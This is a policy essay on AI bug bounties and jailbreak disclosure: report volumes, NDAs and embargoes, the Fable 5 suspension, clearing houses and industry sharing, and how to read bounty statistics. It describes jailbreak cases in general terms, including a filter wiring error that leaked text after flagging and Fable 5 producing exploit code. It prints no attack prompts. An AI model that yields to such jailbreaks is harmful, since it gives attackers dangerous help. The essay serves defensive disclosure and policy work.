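In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 400 reports a month, of which 5% are valid, and staff spend half an hour on each report. They work 200 hours and find 20 valid flaws, or 10 hours per flaw. AI tools then raise the number of reports to 2,000 a month, of which 1.5% are valid. Staff now work 1,000 hours and find 30 valid flaws, or about 33 hours per flaw.

The average doesn't show how little the additional reports add. The extra 1,600 take 800 hours to read and contain only ten more valid flaws, so finding each one takes 80 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. That could still be worthwhile for a flaw that exposes every customer's mail, but not for a typo in a warning message.

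Some AI flaws also take longer than half an hour to check. If each attempt takes five minutes, checking a claim that an attack works 5% of the time takes about five hours. A false claim that an attack works occasionally therefore takes longer to reject than a false claim that it works often.

Session identifiers could greatly reduce the work of screening out invented reports. If a researcher says that an assistant leaked an email at a certain time, staff can look for that session in the developer's logs, and a report invented by an AI tool will have no matching session. Software makers usually can't do this, because their programs run on other people's computers. The check would not work for every product, since some business customers do not let the developer keep logs.

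### Whom each remedy shuts out

Lower rewards deter careful researchers more than people who automate their reports. At GitHub's public rate of $250 for a minor flaw, someone whose reports are valid 1.5% of the time averages $3.75 per report. If a tool writes each report for $1, sending thousands of them is still profitable. A researcher who spends two days on a medium-severity flaw now gets $2,000 instead of at least $4,000, and may decide to work on something else.

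A refundable deposit would deter automated reports more selectively. If the developer keeps a $10 deposit when a report is invalid, the automated sender loses about $6 per report before paying for the tool, while a researcher who is right half the time still gains $120. The developer would have to return the deposit for honest mistakes, or people with uncertain but important findings would stop reporting them.

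| Remedy | Where it has appeared | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Require a working demonstration | Google, GitHub | People who notice a harm but can't build a test; people who would have to generate illegal content |
| Limit reports from newcomers | GitHub | Honest beginners whose first few reports fail |
| Pay proven researchers more and others less | GitHub | Skilled people with little time to build a record |
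| Stop paying | Node.js | People who need the income |
| Take a refundable deposit | Hypothetical | Poorer researchers, and those who want to stay anonymous |
| Reject AI-written text | CSO Online's account of Google's rule | People who found a real flaw but used AI to describe it, including many who don't write English well |
| Pause the programme | Google, Internet Bug Bounty | Almost everyone, including people with serious findings |

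Developers can fairly require a working demonstration for the leaked email, because the researcher can supply the web page and the developer can run it automatically. That requirement doesn't suit a user whose chatbot encouraged self-harm in a long conversation, who may have only one transcript and not want to repeat the experience. Developers can ask for demonstrations in the bounty and accept transcripts through a separate unpaid channel, where there is no money to attract automated reports.

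## Telling other developers, governments and the public

Once a developer has fixed a reported flaw, nobody else learns about it unless the developer or the researcher tells them. It matters who decides whom to tell, how much to tell them and when, because the developer may want to avoid embarrassment and the researcher may want credit.

Most people who could use a warning about a flaw don't need a working attack that exploits it. The table uses a hypothetical universal jailbreak that makes a model answer dangerous biology questions.

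| Who hears of it | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Test and repair their own models | The method, with working examples |
| Businesses that build on the model | Restrict their products until the fix arrives | Affected versions, kind of harm, date of the fix |
| Governments | Look for misuse and judge the developer's response | Severity, the evidence for it and what the developer did; the method only if they run tests |
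| The public | Choose products and check developers' claims | That the flaw existed, how serious it was, and when the developer learned of it and fixed it |

### An embargo that ends and an NDA that doesn't

Suppose a researcher reports this jailbreak on 1 March under a 60-day embargo. The researcher may publish from 30 April, so the developer has a reason to fix the flaw by then or explain why it needs longer. A permanent NDA removes that pressure, because the researcher can't publish even if the developer never fixes the jailbreak. A researcher who breaks an embargo may lose the reward and the safe harbour, while one who breaks an NDA has breached a contract and can be sued.

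The NDAs that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their biological-risk bounties have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's covers the test questions, the classifiers, the models, the identities of other participants, and jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may store, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely, so it could publish a paper about a jailbreak that the participant who submitted it would need permission to write about.

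Some of this secrecy is justified, since Anthropic could hardly share dangerous test questions or unreleased safeguards without a promise of confidentiality. But the same reason doesn't justify keeping secret the mere fact that somebody got past the safeguards.

A developer can also delay publication indefinitely without an NDA. In its bounty programme for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but requires them to wait for written confirmation first, and it sets itself no deadline for giving it.

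NDAs may also put off some of the people a developer most wants to recruit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found mostly critical reactions to OpenAI's biology bounty on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One user interested in the subject wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many qualified people stay away, and OpenAI has not published the number of applicants who refuse to sign.

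### Publishing that a jailbreak exists

The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. An attacker often has to write a program to exploit a published software flaw, but anyone with an account can paste in a published jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks.

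Their proposal is to keep the method secret but report that the jailbreak exists. An NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models have the same flaw.

In the invented case, the notice might state that a researcher reported a universal jailbreak for biology questions on 1 March, that the developer rated it high and that it blocked the technique on 20 March. An attacker would learn very little from this. Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so people should already expect new ones to be found.

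A notice can still reveal too much. If it names the type of technique, attackers have fewer ideas to try, and a variation may still work because many fixes are partial. If it names a model that the developer has not yet fixed, attackers know where to start. These risks justify letting the developer comment on a draft and ask for a detail to be removed, but not letting it block the notice.

In May 2026 Anthropic loosened a confidentiality rule in a similar way for its partners in Project Glasswing, who use its Mythos model to look for software vulnerabilities. According to Quartz (2026), partners may now share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under responsible-disclosure norms. Those findings concern other companies' software, so the change was less embarrassing for Anthropic than a similar rule for jailbreaks of its own models would be.

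In *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, Anthropic gives the public a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. Anthropic mentions no NDA in the document, but it doesn't promise a reply or explain when the sender may publish.

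### What happened to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and received the US government's order against it at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order also covered Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

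Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had found a report that it believed had led to the order, but it was not certain. It called the vulnerabilities in a demonstration minor and previously known, and wrote that other public models could also find them.

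Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its first statement. It then gave the same task to other models, including several of its own older ones, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

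Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, also confirmed that the supposed jailbreak amounted to a request to fix code, according to Willison (2026). According to CNAS, the government complained that Anthropic had not acted immediately. Both accounts can be true, since a developer that thinks a finding is minor has little reason to hurry. The finding was also hard to classify. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out that the same tools can help defenders and attackers, and finding flaws in code is routine work for defenders.

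Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

Telling a government about a flaw can therefore have large effects before anyone agrees on how serious the flaw is. A written report with a severity grade, sent to Anthropic and the government at the same time, would at least have let them argue about the same evidence. Anthropic's draft severity scale was one response to this problem. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks.

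Anthropic also promised to notify the appropriate officials of "significant jailbreaks" and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It said it would join a vulnerability clearing house that the government was setting up under an executive order of 2 June. However, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it made no similar promise to the public.

For researchers, the main result was the unpaid programme for disclosing cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The table compares its terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, with those of the biological-risk bounties.

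| Term | Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anthropic, biological risk | OpenAI, biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| NDA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | None | Up to $35,000 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Publishing the finding | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | The NDA covers all findings |
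| Telling other affected developers | Expressly allowed | No stated exception | No stated exception |

A developer can pay researchers and still leave them free to publish. Anthropic, for example, pays for ordinary software flaws without requiring an NDA. The biology programme could adopt most of the cyber programme's terms while keeping its test questions and full prompts confidential. The cyber programme also has a weakness, because "agreeing the timing" sets no deadline for Anthropic to agree.

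### Flaws that several developers share

A jailbreak found on one company's model often works on others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a weakness that affected safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and published a description as part of its disclosure process. The institute already works with both companies, so it can reach the right staff at each. Two academics, Fire and Rokach, had less success when they told the developers of several leading models about a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Futurism reported that some developers never replied and others said jailbreaks were outside their bounty's scope.

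Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a researcher who finds a vulnerability in several AI services should send a separate report to each organisation. A researcher who has signed an NDA may not be free to do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether participants in the biology bounties may warn a second company at all. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts", so someone who submits a prompt to OpenAI and then sends it to Anthropic could be in breach, even if Claude has the same flaw.

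Publication gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose a jailbreak affects eight developers, each of which has an 80% chance of agreeing to publication within 90 days. If they decide independently and the researcher needs all of them to agree, the chance of publishing on time is

0.8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 17%.

A single fixed date for everybody stops a slow company from delaying the other seven. But that company's users will face more risk from that date if it hasn't fixed the flaw, which is another reason to leave the method out of the notice.

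### A coordination centre or a clearing house

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. It would mainly pass reports of flaws that affect many systems to everyone who needs to act on them, so the person who found a flaw would not have to track down each recipient. FLARE-AI, which several of the same researchers built, now does part of this work, but it is a form, so it can't negotiate a publication date or phone a company that has stopped answering.

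Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a more detailed proposal in August 2026 for an independent clearing house with four functions:

- It would accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, check their identities and have them sign NDAs of limited scope.
- It would grade every report by one rubric, written with input from all the leading developers, and ask outside specialists to check dangerous answers.
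- It would notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo with an end date. It could also hold shared data that developers use to train their classifiers.
- After the embargo, it would pay the finder, help the finder publish with credit, and release statistics on how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model, how serious they are and how long fixes take.

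The clearing house could not order anyone to fix a flaw. Like CERT/CC, it would rely on the embargo's end date, after which a developer that had done nothing could expect the flaw to become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such a body could later give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines, but that would take legislation.

The participating developers would fund the bounties, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't explain who would pay for the clearing house's staff and specialists. If the developers paid for those too, they would be funding an organisation that publishes how long they take to fix flaws, and a developer with poor figures might leave. The clearing house could protect itself by asking for fixed contributions several years in advance. It could also keep grading reports about companies that had left.

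### The exchange that already exists

The Frontier Model Forum already passes some of this information between developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had earlier arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaking vulnerabilities that Anthropic was publishing.

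Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. This rule makes it easier to share an embarrassing flaw, since a rival presumably may not mention it in a sales pitch. The Forum built the legal and technical systems for these exchanges, but it can't make members share anything.

It is hard to tell how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share. In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" among the material that members had exchanged. Three months later the Forum called the first year's results promising and reported "concrete safety and security improvements", but it published no count of flaws shared, members warned or fixes made. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to disclose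 how much members use the information-sharing agreement. A yearly total for each category would show how much they share without helping attackers.

Outsiders know most about a use of the exchange that serves the members' commercial interests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. This suggests that the exchange works when members want it to, but gives little indication of whether a company would warn its rivals of a jailbreak that works only on the rivals' models.

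Only Forum members can join the agreement, and some important developers aren't members. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and to explore sharing with governments. Other groups are also planning exchanges. An alliance that includes Nvidia announced one in August (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). If each exchange has its own members and rules, someone will also have to pass warnings between them.

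The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from formal reports to governments. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will share less if telling one another about a flaw can trigger a legal duty to report it. It recommends voluntary channels for early warnings and near misses, and mandatory reports for serious incidents that meet a precise definition.

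The incentive it describes is real, but if voluntary sharing stayed entirely separate, six companies could know about a dangerous jailbreak while no regulator did. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by requiring companies to report any jailbreak of a certain severity, whether or not they had told their competitors. A company would then gain nothing by withholding the flaw from the Forum.

### Theft, antitrust and delay

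A clearing house that stores working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves. How much they could steal depends largely on how long it keeps each method. If ten jailbreaks arrive each month and developers take two months to fix each one, a clearing house that deletes the method after the fix holds about 20 at a time, while one that keeps everything holds 360 after three years. It needs only the dates and grades for its statistics.

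Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each one has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak method, telling eight of them instead of one raises the risk from 2% to about 15%. But if the other seven aren't warned, their users remain exposed to anyone who finds the jailbreak independently. A coordinator could reduce the risk of a leak by first sending each company a safe test, such as a version of the attack that draws out a harmless secret, and then giving the full method only to companies whose models fail.

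Antitrust law is a more complicated obstacle, because it restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, added to the worry in April 2026 by saying that the division wanted to make sure companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the companies sharing information about model copying were unsure how much the law let them share.

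The companies can ask the government for an opinion first. According to ProMarket, a favourable letter from the Justice Department makes a later case much less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. An official opinion often takes months, according to Just Security. That is far too slow for a single jailbreak, but the companies could ask once about a standing arrangement, such as a clearing house, before it opened.

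The antitrust risk also seems lower for jailbreak reports than for some other kinds of cooperation. A warning that a certain prompt gets past a rival's filter reveals nothing about prices or launch dates. An agreement to hold back models until everyone had fixed a flaw would be much closer to the conduct that antitrust law is meant to prevent. Under the clearing-house proposal, developers would mostly hear from an independent body instead of one another, which should reduce the risk, although a court would still look at what they had agreed to do. Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy an existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

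A third objection is that a clearing house would delay reports. If it spends a week checking the finder's identity and grading the report, developers lose a week they could have spent working on a fix. It could forward urgent reports on the first day and grade them afterwards, and finders should stay free to contact a developer directly. Anthropic has promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. That team will be much less useful if the clearing house holds up the reports.

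### Evaluators who set their own deadlines

Some organisations that test AI models now set their own disclosure terms instead of waiting for developers to offer better ones. The non-profit Transluce published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce generally tells the affected developer about a security vulnerability first and withholds publication for no more than 60 days. It will wait longer only by mutual agreement, if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

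Transluce counts universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards as security vulnerabilities. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of other flaws, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or handles mental health badly. It may publish these immediately if no specific fix exists, or if doing so would help people choose a safer product without helping criminals. An embargo makes little sense when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, because it is meant to give the developer time to do so.

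Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for models that people can download, because nobody can repair the copies already in use. It may also give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. The second exception gives developers a reason to adopt the legal protections discussed earlier.

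Transluce may also sign an NDA to get special access to a system, and the NDA then overrides the 60-day limit. The limit is therefore least certain to apply where an evaluator has the most access. An evaluator could refuse any NDA without an end date, but the developer might then give the access to a less demanding evaluator.

A common standard could make that less likely. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for evaluation organisations, has written one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, it requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. If most evaluators insisted on similar time limits, a developer could not easily find one that would stay silent forever.

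### Deadlines for others and for themselves

Anthropic also uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software, mainly open-source software, and reports them to its maintainers. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days, or another seven for an exploited flaw. If maintainers don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.

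These limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Until then the deadline is 90 days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing the full technical details, so that people have time to install the patch.

Thirty days is a demanding limit for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about one in eight, though some of the reports were probably recent. In June, VulnCheck, a security company, counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed by its own 90-day deadline. Anthropic allows itself exceptions and may have been giving maintainers more time.

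It accepts no such deadline for flaws in its own products. The table compares the limits that apply to different organisations.

| Whose flaw it is | Who finds it | How long the finding stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Other software makers | Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days; 7 if attackers are using it |
| AI developers | Transluce | Up to 60 days, unless both agree to more or an NDA applies |
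| Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU code | External evaluators | Usually no more than 30 business days |
| OpenAI (ordinary security flaws) | Anyone | OpenAI aimed for 90 days in its 2024 rules |
| Anthropic (ordinary security flaws) | Anyone | Until Anthropic confirms in writing; no deadline |
| Anthropic (cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5) | Anyone | Until both agree on the timing |
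| Anthropic and OpenAI (biological risk) | Accepted participants | No end date |

The EU code comes closest to a limit that developers accept for themselves, but it protects only evaluators who meet its conditions.

Jailbreaks are sometimes harder to fix than software bugs, but AI companies have advantages that volunteer maintainers lack, such as large paid staffs and control of the servers their models run on. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the government's order. The jailbreak technique was narrow and the pressure was exceptional, so other jailbreaks may take more than a month to block. Still, the case makes 30 days a reasonable starting point, with extensions for developers that can show progress.

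Anthropic could apply the rules it follows when reporting flaws to others to itself, with one change. After 30 days, a researcher could disclose that a serious jailbreak exists, how severe it is and whether Anthropic has fixed it. The method would stay private until at least 30 days after a fix, and prompts that elicit weapons instructions would never be published.

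## Judging from outside whether a programme works

Regulators, investors and journalists judging whether a programme works can usually see only its rules and the figures its developer chooses to release. The developer holds everything else, including the reports it rejected. Stanford HAI similarly complained that outsiders cannot check developers' own safety tests because companies do not release evaluations that others could repeat.

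A regulator may have the power to demand the missing figures. An investor can require them before investing, and a journalist can at least publish the names of the companies that refused to supply them.

### Figures to ask for

| Figure | What it helps to judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Whether people know about the programme | AI tools can multiply reports without finding more flaws |
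| Share accepted | Whether the rules are clear and the judging is fair | It falls when junk arrives, and rises if the developer admits only proven researchers |
| Time to first answer | Whether anyone reads the reports | The developer may count an automatic reply |
| Time to fix | How long users remain exposed | Averages leave out flaws that are still open, and a partial fix may count as a fix |
| Severity | Whether the programme finds dangerous flaws | The developer usually sets the grades |
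| Duplicates | How many flaws may remain | Staff may disagree about whether two reports describe the same flaw |
| Disputes | Whether researchers trust the grades | There may be none because researchers have no way to appeal |
| Publications allowed | Whether outsiders can check the developer's account | The developer may approve only the flattering ones |

Time to fix is especially easy to misread because the average can leave out reports that are still open. Suppose a developer receives ten serious reports in January and fixes eight in five days each, but the other two are still open at the end of June. The developer can truthfully announce an average time to fix of five days. Better measures are the share of all serious reports fixed within 30 days, which here is 80%, and the age of the oldest open report.

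A figure can also be accurate but cover the wrong flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI usually triages a report within about a day and resolves it within about three weeks. Those response times are good, and the institute found none for Anthropic's or OpenAI's jailbreak bounties. But xAI's programme excludes model behaviour, so its times apply only to conventional security flaws. Barton-Cooper's unanswered jailbreak report went to a separate email address, so it would not have affected them.

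Outsiders can collect some figures themselves. Earlier studies of bug hunters, which Piao and colleagues review, consistently found complaints about slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. A journalist who gathers 20 dated reports from researchers can work out how long a developer took to answer each one. Researchers with a grievance are more likely to share their reports, so the sample will probably make the developer look worse than it is.

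### What a low count can mean

Suppose a developer announces that outsiders found only five valid flaws in its model all year. There are at least four possible explanations, and each should leave different evidence:

- The system may be sound. Skilled people who attack it outside the programme should then fail too.
- The scope may be narrow. The developer will then have rejected many reports as out of scope, and people may be posting those flaws online. Piao and colleagues class 39% of the AI vendors they studied as restrictive, which means that they reject reports of AI flaws or have no reporting channel. A count of zero from one of these vendors is no evidence of safety.
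- The pay may be poor. Few people will then be testing, and not for long.
- Researchers may be afraid of lawsuits or account bans. It helps to ask how many testers' accounts the developer closed and how many it restored. If reports jump after the developer adds a safe harbour or an anonymous form, fear was probably keeping people away.

The six awards that OpenAI's safety programme had made by early June 2026 could fit any of these explanations.

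The most useful additional figure is the number of hours people spent testing. Five flaws found in 5,000 hours suggest a much stronger system than five found in 50. Outsiders should also ask how a developer decided that its pay was adequate. Anthropic calculated in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its top reward of $26,000 was worth $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. That rate applies only to testers who succeed, and most do not.

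Anthropic planned to judge its bounty partly by the number of active testers. It also planned to look for black markets in jailbreaks, because a price there above what the bounty pays would be a sign that the bounty is too small. An outsider could ask Anthropic for both findings.

### What Anthropic's bounties found

Anthropic has published results from several rounds of attacks on its classifiers. It usually reports the hours spent or attempts made as well as the number of flaws found, so these rounds are a good test of how much an outsider can conclude.

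In the 2024 round, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They had to find one technique that made the model answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why it usually gives the total as "over 3,000 hours".

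A count of zero universal jailbreaks leaves out a valuable finding from this round. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had connected the filter to the model. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the filter itself had worked, but a criminal could still have exploited the error.

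The zero also makes the prototype look better than it was, because the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Nobody can jailbreak a model that refuses everything, so outsiders should always ask how often a model refuses harmless questions, along with the attack results.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had offered $30,000 in prizes but paid out $55,000 so that all four received something.

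Anthropic put the total effort at about 3,700 hours and the number of participants at 339, but its safeguards report of May 2025 shows that the 339 were the people who got past the filter on the first question. The count excludes anyone who tried that question and failed, so "four out of 339" overstates how often people succeeded.

Later in 2025, Anthropic opened a bounty on unreleased safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That May, Anthropic wrote that its bounty and other tests had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had effective fixes for all of them. An outsider could learn little from so vague a count. In January 2026, Anthropic gave exact counts for several versions of the safeguards, including an older one that also protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It called a flaw high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at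 least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plainer account of the same work.

| Version of the safeguards | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, with separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
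| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The rate of high-risk flaws fell by almost three-quarters between the older version and the final one, but the counts are small. At the older version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average. If flaws turn up independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence of improvement, because at the older version's rate, people would find none in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time.

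Anthropic also changed the questions and the reward structure between rounds, and testers presumably learned from experience. If they became more skilled, the safeguards may have improved more than the figures indicate.

The zeros also depend on the definition of "universal". For these counts, Anthropic required a jailbreak to get answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk flaw in the final version got answers to at least six. Elsewhere in the same paper, Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and by that definition the final version had one.

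The version in the third row is the strongest reason not to rely on a bounty that finds no flaws. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote. A reader who saw only the bounty's results would have thought that version safer than it was.

If testers find nothing in *n* hours, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per hour, at 95% confidence. Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours on the final version, so the true rate could be as high as one every 570 hours. Four people working full-time would put in that many hours in under four weeks. This estimate assumes that attackers are about as good as the testers, and some will be better.

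### Whether the safeguards improved

The value of a bounty depends largely on what the developer does with the reports, and Anthropic's record on this is fairly good. Further testing showed that classifiers which read questions and answers separately could miss harm visible only when the two were read together, so Anthropic combined them. It then reduced needless refusals and computation. The first practical version of the classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The final version refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and adds about 1% to computation.

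Anthropic also tested how quickly it could learn from reports. It split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 round by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it one to two hours, though releasing it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more of the harmless questions in one set of advanced biology questions, 21.5% compared with 17.9% before.

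This is better evidence than a count of jailbreaks, because it shows that outsiders' work could stop later attacks. But the later attacks came from the same group in the same contest, and attackers with different ideas would be a harder test.

In the same report, Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. An independent group could check this by keeping a list of published jailbreaks, trying them every day and counting the days on which at least one worked. The group would need the developer's permission.

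Bounties can also test a developer's monitoring, and Anthropic lists this among the aims of its current programme. Because the company knows when participants got past its safeguards, it can check whether its monitoring detected those attacks. If it detected only six out of ten, it probably misses many attacks by criminals too. An outsider should ask what share of the successful attacks was detected, which the developer can disclose without revealing how the attacks worked.

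### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicate reports help to estimate how many flaws nobody has reported. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that groups A and B independently test the same version of a model. Group A finds 20 flaws, group B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Group B has therefore found half of group A's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws there are, its 15 flaws are half the total, which is

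20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the groups have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain unseen.

The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are much easier to find than others. A model might have 50 flaws, 20 easy to find and 30 hard. Each group has an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each group finds 19 flaws, and about 13 of them are the same, nearly all easy. The formula gives a total of about 28. The groups have found about 25 different flaws, so only about three seem to remain, when about 25 actually do.

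Shared methods have the same effect. If both groups learned from the same online guides, they will find many of the same flaws and overlook the same ones. The large overlap then makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. Hiring a third group with the same training would make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If group A tests only text and group B mostly tests images, they will find few of the same flaws even if both are thorough. A bounty that pays only the first finder can also reduce the overlap, because people may not report a flaw they know someone else has reported.

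The result also depends on how staff identify duplicates, which is difficult for jailbreaks. If they decide that two of the ten matching pairs are not duplicates, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5. The number of different flaws found rises only from 25 to 27, so the estimated number unseen roughly doubles, from 5 to 10.5.

An outsider can still use the method to challenge a claim that a bounty has found nearly everything. If the method gives a high estimate of the flaws remaining, and the groups tested the same things and reported everything they found, the true number is probably at least that high. A low estimate may just mean that the groups think alike. In the Chromium data described earlier, the flaws that attackers exploited differed from those that staff reported and from those that outsiders reported, so even two very different groups of testers may miss what attackers find.

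### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's Index is the best-known attempt to compare developers from outside. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Bounties are one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment area. The institute looks mainly for programmes that reward or recognise people who report unsafe model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, and gives less attention to ordinary software bugs. Its criteria include a programme's scope and rewards, how the company responds to flaws and discloses them, and whether it publishes the programme's rules and results.

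Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in Risk Assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed, and the institute found no public bounty at any of the four. A C means a company's assessments are partial and have little external input.

The C+ grades that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite in a passage about disclosure also cover dangerous-capability tests, trials with human participants and outside reviews. Bounties have no separate grade. The experts chose their own weights, but if they had weighted every indicator equally, bounties would make up a sixth of Risk Assessment and about 3% of a company's overall grade, so a company could close its bounty with little effect on its grade.

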